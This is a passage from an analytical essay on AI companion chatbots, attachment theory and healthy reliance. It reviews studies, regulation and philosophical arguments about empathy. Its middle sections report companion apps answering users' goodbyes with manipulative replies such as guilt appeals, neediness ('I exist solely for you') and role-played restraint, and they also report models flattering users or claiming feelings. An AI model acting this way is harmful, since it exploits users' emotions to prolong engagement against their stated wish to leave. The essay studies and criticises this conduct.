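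Less acute cases are easier to test systematically. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a benchmark from Reddit posts in which people described close relationships with AI. From 53 detailed accounts, they identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot, confiding in it and preferring it to people. They used other AI models to write 368 messages showing these behaviours, then sent the messages to four models current in mid-2025: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

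A fifth model then rated each reply for features that reinforce companionship, such as flattery, claims to have human feelings, attempts to keep the user talking and suggestions that AI is better than people. It also rated each reply for features that maintain boundaries, such as refusing to act human, admitting limitations and pointing the user towards other people or professional help. All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Presenting AI as better than people, the most worrying feature, was the rarest.

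In one message, a user told the chatbot that it was the only one who truly understood them. Gemma replied that this brightened its day, "in a manner of speaking". Claude said it was glad to help but also encouraged the user to nurture relationships with people, who can be physically present and grow alongside them. Tom's better reply does much the same.

Kaffee and colleagues say their most concerning result is that the models set fewer boundaries when users were more vulnerable, but their comparison of the models is more mixed. On messages from vulnerable users, Claude and Gemma set few boundaries, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set more.

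It also isn't clear that a response that sets fewer boundaries is worse. When a user mentioned anxiety and depression and called the conversations a lifesaver, Phi-4 recommended a mental health professional. Claude said that it was okay not to be okay and that the user's feelings were valid. On Johnson's account, a frightened person needs comfort first and may take an immediate referral as a polite refusal. She would also hesitate to count "I'm always ready to listen" against a chatbot, since we would praise a sister for sincerely saying it. The benchmark can therefore help show whether a model encourages a bond, but it is a poor measure of whether the model meets a need. Each test was also a single message, so it can't show whether a chatbot's comfort later helped someone call a friend.

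### When users say goodbye

When a user says goodbye, he makes it unusually clear that he needs to go, perhaps because he has to sleep or his wife has come home. A chatbot that responds to that need will let him leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o posed as the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said that it was leaving. The researchers ran 200 of these conversations on each app, and two people judged whether the companion's last reply was emotionally manipulative.

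The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, which averages 37% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras at the time.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics in an experiment with 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

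| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average time people stayed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | Not applicable | 16 seconds |
| Hint of something to miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
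| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds |

(The sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, made up 3% of manipulative replies. Some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people longer. According to the paper's abstract, they increased engagement by up to 14 times, which roughly matches the increase in messages sent. The largest increase in time was about sixfold, which added less than a minute and a half.

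Hinting at something to miss kept people in the conversation partly by making them curious, while the other tactics seemed to work partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening.

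A delay of a minute does little harm by itself. The participants were paid and new to the chatbot, and they had to say goodbye, whereas many users just close the app. In three sets of real conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a farewell, although farewells were more common in longer conversations. We therefore don't know how much time these replies add for ordinary users, or whether regular users learn to ignore them.

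The audit also doesn't show that anyone at these companies wrote the lines on purpose. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character playing a jealous vampire might grab a user's arm because the role calls for it. Some users may want this. But a company can measure how long people stay, and it has little reason to remove a line that keeps them, even though Flourish shows that a companion can say goodbye without pleading.

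The most effective tactic, hinting at something to miss, may not drive users away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the needy one and 74 after the one about grabbing an arm. It was 43 after the hint of something to miss, even though people rated that reply as more manipulative than the neutral one. However, a later summary from the HBS AI Institute (2026) reports that people who sensed manipulation were less likely to stay because they were curious.

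A human partner sometimes says "You're leaving already?" too, and it can be a real bid for closeness. It becomes a problem when she says it every time her husband goes out. Being a secure base includes letting someone go. Johnson's father offered to pay her fare home, but he didn't tell her at the dock that he existed solely for her.

### Caregiving capture

De Freitas thinks that needy replies take advantage of a user's urge to comfort others as well as the wish to be comforted. Psychologists describe a caregiving system, alongside the attachment system, that makes us want to comfort someone who seems distressed. Suppose Tom's companion consoles him and then begs him not to go. If he leaves, he loses a source of comfort, and he may also feel that he is abandoning someone who needs him. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture".

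He adds that it might explain why some users see less of other people. They might be giving the chatbot the care they would otherwise give to a friend or a parent. The usual explanations are that a chatbot satisfies their need for company or that they find people too unpredictable.

The idea is plausible, but his own experiment gives it little support. The needy reply kept people for the shortest time of the five, and guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed. But the participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and it would be strange to feel responsible for it so soon. Attached users may react differently. One participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told her companion that it had helped keep her alive, and that she felt guilty about not making more time for it. The chatbot had just expressed support and admiration for her, so a user can apparently feel this guilt even when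 the chatbot hasn't asked for anything.

De Freitas makes two predictions that no one has tested. The first is that needy replies will work better on more attached users. Researchers could randomly give some people a companion that remembers them and confides in them, give others a more impersonal one, and see whether a plea delays the first group longer. The second is that guilt and a sense of responsibility for the chatbot will help explain why users see less of other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort users seek from it. This will be harder to test because losing touch with friends may itself make a man feel more responsible for his chatbot, if it is the only one left who seems to need him.

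The argument doesn't imply that needing care is manipulative. Priya will have bad days too, and if she asks Tom to stay home on one of them, he learns that she needs him. A chatbot's plea could be true in the same way only if the chatbot can need something.

### When does reliance become overreliance?

Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate how people rely on a companion from the harm that may result. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which they don't consider a problem in itself. They call it overreliance when it grows more intense or compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. Overreliance in this sense is close to Johnson's idea of ineffective dependency, though she wouldn't treat intensity alone as a bad sign.

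The Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. The researchers applied it to 114 conversation histories from 110 adults, leaving out those that consisted only of storytelling. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but they found signs of harm in only 12 (10.5%).

The 63% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common behaviours were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion, which many contented users presumably do. Behaviours that would worry Johnson more were rare. Five histories included a user saying they had no need to talk to others, and one included a user compulsively returning to the chatbot. But the researchers acknowledge that transcripts often can't show compulsive use or what people have stopped doing offline.

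Their count of harms has a similar problem because it includes dependency and attachment. One of their examples of dependency is a woman who repeatedly talked to her chatbot about her family and her relationship, and thanked it for making her feel better. Johnson would call that comfort. The chatbot also helped her consider other people's points of view and encouraged her to seek support from them. When she did talk to others about her problems, she said the chatbot had helped her improve as a person. In that exchange, her reliance looks more like a success than a harm, though other parts of her conversations were much darker.

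The taxonomy is still useful because it separates different kinds of behaviour. Asking a chatbot for comfort is different from letting it decide whether to end a relationship. One woman told her chatbot that she would hold it responsible if she broke up with her boyfriend and things went badly. Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the intervention to the behaviour. If a user keeps deferring to the chatbot, for example, they suggest that it ask what she thinks before giving an opinion. That seems more helpful than telling her to log off.

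Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are also looking for early warning signs. They are reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users, according to *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026). Court documents can show how a relationship went wrong, but not how many others began the same way and turned out fine, so the researchers will need to compare these cases with relationships that caused no apparent harm to find a real warning sign.

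### What companies and governments call unhealthy

Some developers define unhealthy reliance in terms that Johnson might largely accept. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It described the concern as exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. It also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to include supporting users' ties with other people.

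The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 allows forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude may give emotional support, but should show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. This comes close to effective dependency, although users' approval is an imperfect guide. Cheng's participants trusted the agreeable chatbot more, and some would presumably have endorsed relying on it. Publishing the constitution also doesn't guarantee that Claude follows it.

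Governments have mostly focused on issues other than whether a chatbot responds to what the user needs. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI if users might otherwise be misled. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know are minors to take breaks. The law doesn't define unhealthy reliance. The journalist Laura Karpas reports in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety, and that most of these bills focus on disclosure rather than manipulative design.

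Telling users that they are talking to an AI is worthwhile, but it won't do much to make a chatbot respond to what they need. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users already know. In Cheng's experiment, knowing also didn't protect people from the effects of a chatbot agreeing with them.

China's 2026 rules on human-like AI go further. Besides notice of termination, they require measures against addiction and extra protection for children and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Companies must also assess a service's safety before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists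 emotional dependence among the risks that have become more prominent.

Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan, compared a draft of these rules with laws in California and New York in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). She argues that the American laws let people decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervene only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the design.

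Johnson's view doesn't fully match either approach. She would probably welcome China's attention to design, since a companion that begs users to stay is a poor safe haven even for people who chose it freely. But she denied that anyone can be overdependent, so she would object to treating emotional dependence as a risk in itself. De Freitas similarly writes that attachment can be beneficial, and recommends keeping the features that support it, such as availability and empathy, while removing guilt appeals and pretended distress.

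Measures against addiction that rely on counting hours could easily miss the difference. A time limit would interrupt a user who was rehearsing a difficult apology, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from telling Tom to give up on Priya, which takes a few seconds. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before releasing them. Such a test could send each companion several hundred messages like Tom's and count how often it encouraged the user to talk to his wife. It would also have to include messages about marriages in which that was bad advice.

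## Does it matter if a chatbot feels nothing and needs nothing?

Suppose Tom's chatbot passed that test and always encouraged him to talk to Priya when that was good advice. On the evening he missed the promotion, it would have given him a kinder and more useful reply than she did. But Priya would probably notice within a week or two if Tom stopped confiding in her, and be hurt, whereas it is hard to see how deleting the app could hurt the chatbot.

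The last two of the six questions concern this difference: whether the user matters to the chatbot (engagement) and whether care goes both ways (mutuality). Some people think that the answer to both is obviously no, and that nobody should rely on a chatbot for comfort. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A safe other, meaning someone whose support is dependable enough to make relying on them healthy, must be someone to whom you matter.
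2. You can matter only to someone whom your joys and troubles can affect.
3. Your joys and troubles probably don't affect present chatbots.
4. So if a chatbot comforts you, your comfort rests on a false belief.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the premises are true, a chatbot probably isn't a safe other, but a user could know that and still feel better after talking to it. The premises are also open to doubt.

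### Does a safe other have to care?

Johnson describes a family therapy session with Adam, a hostile teenager who had been in trouble. His father, Steve, reached out to him and wept over having failed him. Adam said he had felt like a loser and assumed his father saw him that way too. He now told Steve, "It's like, I matter to you", and thought he might be able to turn things around. Steve had shown that Adam's problems could make him cry, but he hadn't solved any of them.

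But Johnson defines A.R.E. by what the relying person perceives. If Steve had been acting convincingly, Adam would have felt the same relief and perhaps the same courage. A defender of chatbots can therefore argue that the benefit comes entirely from feeling that you matter, whether or not you do.

The actor's tears would cause trouble later by misleading Adam about what to expect from his father. The psychologist Anat Perry thinks much of empathy's purpose is to help us make this sort of prediction. According to *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), genuine human empathy changes what we expect about closeness and future commitment, but does this less well when it takes little effort or is automated. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) summarizes experiments that varied how much effort went into telling a story and responding to it. The more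 human effort people perceived, the more empathy, trust and support there tended to be.

On this account, caring is valuable because it makes support dependable. A friend who cares will drive you to hospital at three in the morning, and will ring if you go quiet for a month. But support can be dependable for other reasons. We rely on lifeguards without supposing that they love us, because somebody trains them and checks that they turn up. Good design, sensible laws and a stable company might do the same for a chatbot. Companies have often failed to provide that stability, but that is a business failure unrelated to whether chatbots feel.

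But a lifeguard's kind of dependability wouldn't have satisfied Adam, who wanted to matter to his father, not just to be fathered well. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Likewise, a daughter who could choose between a father who loved her and an actor whose pretence she would never detect would surely choose the father.

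So mattering to someone is worth having for its own sake. It is less clear that healthy reliance has to include it, since the actor's daughter might still grow up confident and autonomous, as effective dependency requires.

### What does empathy require?

Much of the dispute is about the word "empathy", which covers several abilities. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* distinguishes recognizing what someone feels (cognitive empathy), sharing the feeling (emotional empathy), and being concerned for the person and ready to help (motivational empathy). The paper predicts that AI will do quite well at recognizing feelings, but holds that AI in its current form can't share them or be concerned for the person. If a chatbot tells Tom that it shares his disappointment, the statement is untrue, however well worded.

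Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that AI can't replace human empathy in health care, and that better engineering won't change this, because AI has no experience of its own with which to share a patient's. The sociologist Sherry Turkle has long argued similarly that simulated feeling is never feeling and simulated love is never love. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, adds that an AI gives up nothing to respond, so its response doesn't show the recipient that they are uniquely important. *Why care resists coding* emphasizes mutual vulnerability and having someone who is answerable for the care. It objects mainly to AI that takes over part of a clinician's relationship with patients, and much less to AI that assists the clinician.

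Perry makes a good point about effort, but effort is evidence of caring, not the caring itself. A mother who comforts her baby easily and with pleasure doesn't care less than one who has to force herself out of bed. Effort mostly helps us tell care from politeness. A chatbot's sympathy takes no effort, so it is poor evidence that the chatbot cares, but the lack of effort doesn't show that it doesn't care.

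On the other side, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, look at how AI's replies make people feel rather than debate whether AI can really be empathic. They point out that human empathy has serious faults. People tire of empathizing, avoid empathizing with strangers, favour their own group, and sometimes treat others unfairly for the sake of the person they feel for. In their informal tests, ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies.

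*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that a companion's replies fit the user so well partly because the companion feels nothing. People's own feelings often make them worse at reading others. When Tom tells Priya about the promotion, for instance, she may be too worried about the mortgage to notice how humiliated he is.

Others would define empathy differently. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* replies to critics that empathy in health care usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so requiring AI to feel is a stricter standard. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes defining empathy by the functions it serves in different kinds of relationship. These proposals are reasonable for their purposes. For example, a patient who dreads needles wants the nurse to understand her fear but probably doesn't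 want the nurse to feel it too.

But we can't tell from any definition of empathy whether a user matters to a chatbot. A good con artist understands his victim's feelings and conveys that understanding well, without caring about the victim. Adam would not have been reassured to learn that his father understood him perfectly but didn't care what became of him.

Whether caring requires feeling is a harder question. A father who is numb with depression may feel almost nothing when his daughter rings in tears, and still get dressed and drive to her. She would be right to think she matters to him. So perhaps your troubles can "affect" someone in the relevant sense by moving them to act, even if they don't stir any emotion. That would make the second premise easier to satisfy, but chatbots still don't clearly satisfy it. A chatbot changes its replies when a user is upset, but as far as anyone knows,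 it has nothing of its own to give up for that user, whereas the father gives up his evening.

### Can a user's troubles affect a chatbot?

Nobody knows for certain whether any current chatbot has experiences. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on how a system processes information can accept that a chatbot might have it now or in the future, but most of those who think it depends on a living body can't. A chatbot's statements about itself are little help in deciding between these views. Companies train chatbots on vast amounts of human writing, so one could produce "I was worried about you" without feeling any worry. Companies can also train a chatbot to deny having feelings, so its denials don't prove much either.

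Heavy users also disagree about whether AI is sentient. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, 27.2% of Replika users thought it already was and 16.5% thought it never would be. Among ChatGPT users, the figures were 8.9% and 32.7%. Most of the rest expected AI to become sentient eventually, typically within about ten years. We can't tell from this whether using Replika persuades people that AI is sentient or whether people who already think so prefer Replika.

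Consciousness wouldn't be enough for engagement. Everyone on Helen's bus is conscious, but she matters to hardly any of them. For her to matter to her chatbot, the chatbot would have to be better or worse off in some way when things went well or badly for her. It is also hard to say what "the chatbot" would be, because the same model may be talking to many other people at that moment, and what makes this companion Helen's may be little more than some instructions and a record of her past conversations.

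If chatbots turned out to have feelings, Helen might at last matter to her companion, but she would also have to ask whether she was treating it decently. It would be a being that had to answer her at any hour, couldn't leave, and could disappear whenever a company decided to stop running it.

For now, it seems reasonable to accept the third premise with the word "probably" in it. We should be less sure of it than we are that a toaster feels nothing, and be ready to revise it.

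### Do users hold a false belief?

Many users don't think a chatbot cares about them. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports interviews in which almost all participants described AI empathy as a simulation. Most thought the essential difference from human empathy was that a chatbot can't resonate with a person or care. One said that you get to "fake yourself into believing that they really do have empathy" because it is more comforting.

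In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at an average of 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, though only 27.2% thought AI was already sentient. Even if everyone in that group had answered 10, the others would still have averaged above 5. Many users therefore love the chatbot without believing that it can feel anything now.

Inzlicht and colleagues compare this to fiction. We can care about a television character we know doesn't exist, and people may feel cared for by a chatbot in much the same way. Similarly, someone standing on a glass floor at the top of a tower can know it will hold and still be frightened. Helen can know that the app doesn't care about her and still feel cared for. Her comfort then rests on an impression she doesn't endorse, not on a false belief.

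Users' beliefs about a chatbot still make some difference. Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025), in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, cite research in which people led to see an AI as benevolent trusted it more and found it more empathic than people led to see it as manipulative or as having no intentions. In other experiments, people value a reply less if they think an AI wrote it. So part of the comfort probably depends on believing that the chatbot has good intentions, and a user who sincerely believes this may well be mistaken.

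The comparison with fiction also has a limit, because a viewer who cries over a character in a drama doesn't count on that character after a bad day at work. Someone who relies on pretending that a chatbot cares has to keep up the pretence, and that may be hardest when she most needs comfort. In a hospital corridor, she might suddenly remember that she is typing to a program. Researchers could measure how much this matters by asking attached users to contact their companions after a real setback, reminding half of them partway through that the companion can't care, and comparing how long the relief lasts in each group.

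### God, pets and remembered people

Attachment theorists already accept that people draw security from figures who can't hug them, can't talk or are no longer alive. In an expanded version of the theory, people look for signs of warmth and competence, and anyone or anything that seems to have both may become a source of security, but only if turning to it in times of need keeps bringing relief. A chatbot seems to fit this description quite well, but the figures the theorists have in mind resemble a chatbot only in some respects.

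| Source of security | What it shares with a chatbot | What it has that a chatbot probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| God, to a believer | No body, and available at any hour | Love for the believer, in the believer's own view |
| A pet | Comfort without human understanding or judgment | Feelings, needs and a warm body |
| A dead parent or spouse | Nothing can affect them now | A past in which they really did care |
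| A child's blanket | It feels nothing, and the child need not think it does | Something to hold, often associated with a parent |

The American theologian Gordon Kaufman wrote that the idea of God is that of "an absolutely adequate attachment-figure", always reliable and always available. Psychologists can study the comfort believers get from prayer without settling whether God exists, and that comfort is good evidence that perceived engagement can make people feel secure. But believers sincerely think that God loves them, and their confidence may suffer if they feel he has ignored their prayers. The comparison therefore works best for users who really think a chatbot loves them, and they are the ones most likely to be mistaken. Someone who takes comfort from a chatbot while thinking it feels nothing is more like a person who prays without believing that anyone is listening. Some people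 find that calming, but we wouldn't normally say that they rely on God.

Pets show that a source of comfort needn't understand us, but not that it needn't feel anything. Tom's dog doesn't know what a promotion is but is plainly pleased when he comes home, while his chatbot can discuss the promotion at length but is probably never pleased about anything. Owners often describe their pets as loving, accepting and trustworthy, and they may well be right about the first two.

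A widow who steadies herself by remembering what her husband used to tell her is relying on someone who can't feel anything now. But he did love her, so her comfort rests on a true belief about the past. Helen can also remember evenings she really spent with her app, but if the third premise is true, the app never cared about her.

The blanket is the best comparison for users who know what they are talking to. According to the expanded theory, people can come to feel safe with any object, place or substance that they repeatedly associate with relief, without being deceived about what it is. But the theory treats such objects only as safe havens. They don't encourage or guide people, so they don't help them grow as a responsive person does. A chatbot can offer encouragement and guidance, as a teacher can, even if it doesn't care about the user. The theory wasn't developed for something like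 this. We can't determine from these comparisons whether a chatbot can be a secure base, so we have to look at how its users fare.

The theorists also usually give these figures a supporting role. Most adults have several sources of security, mainly close friends, partners or relatives, and to a lesser extent pets, groups and God. Someone can accept a dog as an attachment figure without thinking that a dog would be enough.

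### When only one side has needs

Even if feeling that she matters to a chatbot gives a user all the engagement she needs, the relationship still lacks mutuality, because she has nobody to look after. Some chatbots say they need the user when she tries to leave, but this makes her feel needed without giving her anyone to help.

In emotionally focused therapy, the turning points, or "change events", require two people with needs. One partner risks asking for comfort, and the other answers. When George asked Dianne for reassurance, he had good reason to fear her answer, because she had been so angry. Since she could have refused, her reassurance gave him a reason to expect more of people. A companion chatbot would also have reassured him, but it would say something similar to almost anyone, so he might have learned only to expect kindness from chatbots.

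George also had to answer Dianne's own request for closeness, which was probably the harder part for a man used to retreating. He learned that he could be of some use to her, which no amount of comfort from a chatbot could have taught him.

Yirmiya and Fonagy make a related argument about psychotherapy, comparing therapy with present AI to "the sound of one hand clapping". They study mentalizing, the ability to understand what people do in terms of their thoughts and feelings. Clients develop it partly by wondering about the therapist's mind, and by having misunderstandings with the therapist that the two of them repair. Wondering what a chatbot is thinking has little benefit, and Yirmiya and Fonagy regard its misunderstandings as mechanical errors, not as one mind failing to understand another.

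But they also suggest that imagining a mind behind the chatbot might still exercise a person's ability to mentalize, and say that only research can show whether this is enough for real psychological growth. That caution seems right, since people who read novels also practise understanding minds that don't exist. The man who protested that his chatbot wasn't listening, and then got better advice, may have learned that it is worth protesting, whatever was happening inside the chatbot.

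A user doesn't get to practise responding to someone else. With Priya, Tom has to notice when she is tired, choose his moment, and put up with a clumsy answer. He may bring her tea when she wants to be left alone, and she will tell him so. He can be considerate to a chatbot, just as a child can look after a doll, but the chatbot, like the doll, won't let him know when he has got it wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people do less for each other when they think AI can do it. Shastry and Gray (2026), in *Go Cry to Gpt*, found in four preregistered studies that seeing AI as capable of empathy made people more willing to leave empathizing to ChatGPT. Participants asked fewer empathic questions, were less inclined to help, and spent less time comforting others. These are short-term effects, so they don't show that anyone's ability to comfort people declined. They suggest that a friend of Helen's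 might be slower to ring after her bad day because he assumes the app has already comforted her.

*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people will stop asking each other for empathy and stop giving it. Asking a friend for sympathy is often an imposition, and the friend may offer unwelcome advice instead, so a chatbot that is always available and sympathetic is appealing. But if Tom never imposes on his friends, they may feel less able to impose on him, and he could end up with friends who like him but don't ring him when they're in trouble.

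Inzlicht and colleagues share some of these worries. They compare handing over empathy to AI with relying on GPS so much that you can no longer find your way around your own town. But they add that AI could also help people get better at expressing empathy, for example by helping them see past their own biases. Which of these happens probably depends on whether someone asks a chatbot how to comfort a friend or sends the friend to the chatbot.

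None of this shows that every relationship has to be mutual. Clients don't comfort their therapists, and few people would count that against therapy. A nurse who has looked after patients all day and her mother all evening may want half an hour with a chatbot that needs nothing from her. She already gets plenty of practice caring for people. The same half hour would be worse for a man who has nobody to care for and stops trying to find anyone.

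### Irreplaceable or only unreplaced?

A chatbot doesn't necessarily fail Johnson's first tenet, about irreplaceable others, just because a company can make as many copies of it as it likes. A jeweller could make an exact copy of a wedding ring, and most widows would still want the original. The ring's history makes it irreplaceable to its owner, even though it feels nothing and needs nothing.

Something is merely unreplaced if its owner would accept an equally good substitute but hasn't yet come across one. Helen probably regards her kettle this way. Users who mourn an altered chatbot seem to want more than an equally good substitute. Yet those who try to rebuild a lost companion elsewhere would apparently accept a new version if it was similar enough. Their attachment is more particular than a wish for any pleasant chatbot, but less particular than the widow's attachment to her ring.

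If a company moved Helen's companion to new machines overnight, with every memory and habit of speech intact, and deleted the old copy, she would probably not mind when she found out. It's not clear what she would have lost. If someone replaced her sister with a perfect double, Helen might not notice for years, but she would be horrified to learn of it, partly because her real sister would be somewhere else, missing her.

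Johnson's couples also want to be irreplaceable to each other. Kate was hurt because she thought Sam could do without her. Users can come to think of a chatbot as irreplaceable, and that may be enough for Johnson's first tenet, which requires only that the person deem the other irreplaceable. But nothing suggests that the user is irreplaceable to the chatbot. If a stranger picked up Helen's phone and typed that he'd had a terrible day at the pharmacy, the app would reply with the same sympathy.

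## Whose reliance on a chatbot is likely to be healthy?

The same sympathetic reply from the app could affect Helen and the stranger differently. Helen might feel better and ring her sister, while the stranger might feel better for ten minutes and then ask the app to say it again. Attachment theory makes some predictions about who will react which way, based mainly on what people already expect from each other.

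### What attachment theory predicts

Partners eventually tire of an anxious person's requests for reassurance, as Sarah did with Andrew, but a chatbot doesn't. If dependable comfort teaches people to expect comfort, an anxious user might gradually need to ask less. But endless reassurance could also strengthen the habit, because every reply rewards the user for asking and leaves the fear untested. Andrew was afraid that Sarah would leave, and she could prove him wrong by staying after a quarrel, but a chatbot can't offer that proof because it isn't able to leave.

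Chatbots appeal to avoidant users mainly because they make no demands. A man who hates being needed can tell a chatbot about his worst day and close the app mid-answer. He might find that talking about his feelings is bearable and eventually try it with his wife, or he might lose his last reason to open up to her. He might also never confide in a chatbot at all, since avoidant people dislike needing anyone or anything.

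Securely attached users should be at the least risk. They usually have several people to turn to, so a chatbot is likely to be an extra source of comfort. They may also benefit the least from it.

For both insecure groups, then, the theory can explain either a good outcome or a bad one, so we have to look at what happens to actual users.

### Are anxious users at risk?

The most direct evidence of risk comes from a survey of 504 Chinese users of conversational AI, whose average age was about 23 (Heng and Zhang, *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). People with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, such as trying to cut down and failing (a correlation of 0.48). Emotional attachment to the AI accounted for part of this link. The rest appeared only among people who tended to see AI as humanlike, for example by agreeing that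 it is alive.

That makes sense if reassurance works better when it seems to come from someone. But emotional attachment and problematic use correlated at 0.80, so strongly that the two questionnaires may have been measuring much the same thing. Most participants also reported little problematic use, and the average score was 2.1 on a five-point scale.

*Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 612 Chinese users that asked about benefits, found much more positive results. Users who were more attached to their companions were less lonely and had higher well-being and a clearer sense of who they were. These in turn were associated with more social activity offline, as we would expect if the companions were acting as a secure base.

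Neither survey can show what caused what. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that something else in the person's life may cause both insecurity and AI use.

In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analysed 19,930 of their messages. More anxious users were more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT (a standardized effect of 0.43, fairly large). They also trusted its information more (0.27) and were somewhat more likely to say it had changed how they wrote, learned or communicated (0.19). But they didn't send more messages, so a company that counted messages to find vulnerable users would miss them.

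The researchers also read 100 messages from very anxious users and 100 from very avoidant ones. Most were about homework or other practical matters. The researchers classed 13 of the anxious users' messages as self-expression, including "Can you please love me?" Each set came from only ten people, so one or two of them could account for much of the difference between the groups.

More anxious users also reported slightly larger gains in self-efficacy (0.13). But the questions were about whether people felt more capable and efficient with ChatGPT's help, and someone who couldn't manage without it could truthfully answer yes. The gains therefore may not be evidence of a secure base.

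Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, found a different result among 361 American chatbot users, about half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. Anxious people didn't use chatbots more often or find them more comforting. They were only slightly more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than people (a correlation of 0.15).

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' measure of emotional engagement asked whether people found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people. They also recruited people who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in two weeks, whereas Greenwood and Shang included anyone who had ever used a chatbot. One guess that fits both results is that anxious people generally find chatbots easy to talk to, but only those who use them regularly find them especially comforting.

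### A trial with anxious and lonely students

The best evidence that insecure people can benefit comes from a randomized trial reported in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to use a chatbot called Kai for 12 weeks, attend weekly group therapy or wait. By the end, the students with Kai scored about two points better on a 21-point scale of anxiety symptoms than those who had waited. The advantage was larger for students who were lonely, insecure or poorly supported.

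| Characteristic | Kai's advantage when it was high | Kai's advantage when it was low |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 2.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Attachment anxiety | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Attachment avoidance | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Perceived social support | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |

The tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average can't easily explain the results, because the students on the waiting list were equally anxious and lonely. The results still call for caution, because the Kai group's symptoms fell by only 0.9 points and the rest of its advantage came from the waiting students getting worse. The students in group therapy got worse by about the same amount, so the therapy, given in groups of around 20, may have been easy to outperform.

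Lonely students also used Kai about twice as much, writing around 2,500 words a week compared with 1,200 for the least lonely. Students who sent more messages improved more, and this statistically accounted for the extra benefit to lonely and insecure students. But students chose how many messages to send, and some may have sent more because they were already finding the app helpful.

The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that heavy use helps anxious people in Israel and harms them in China. Heng and Zhang asked whether people had trouble cutting down, while Shoshani and colleagues asked how anxious and depressed people felt. An anxious student could feel calmer and also find the app hard to give up.

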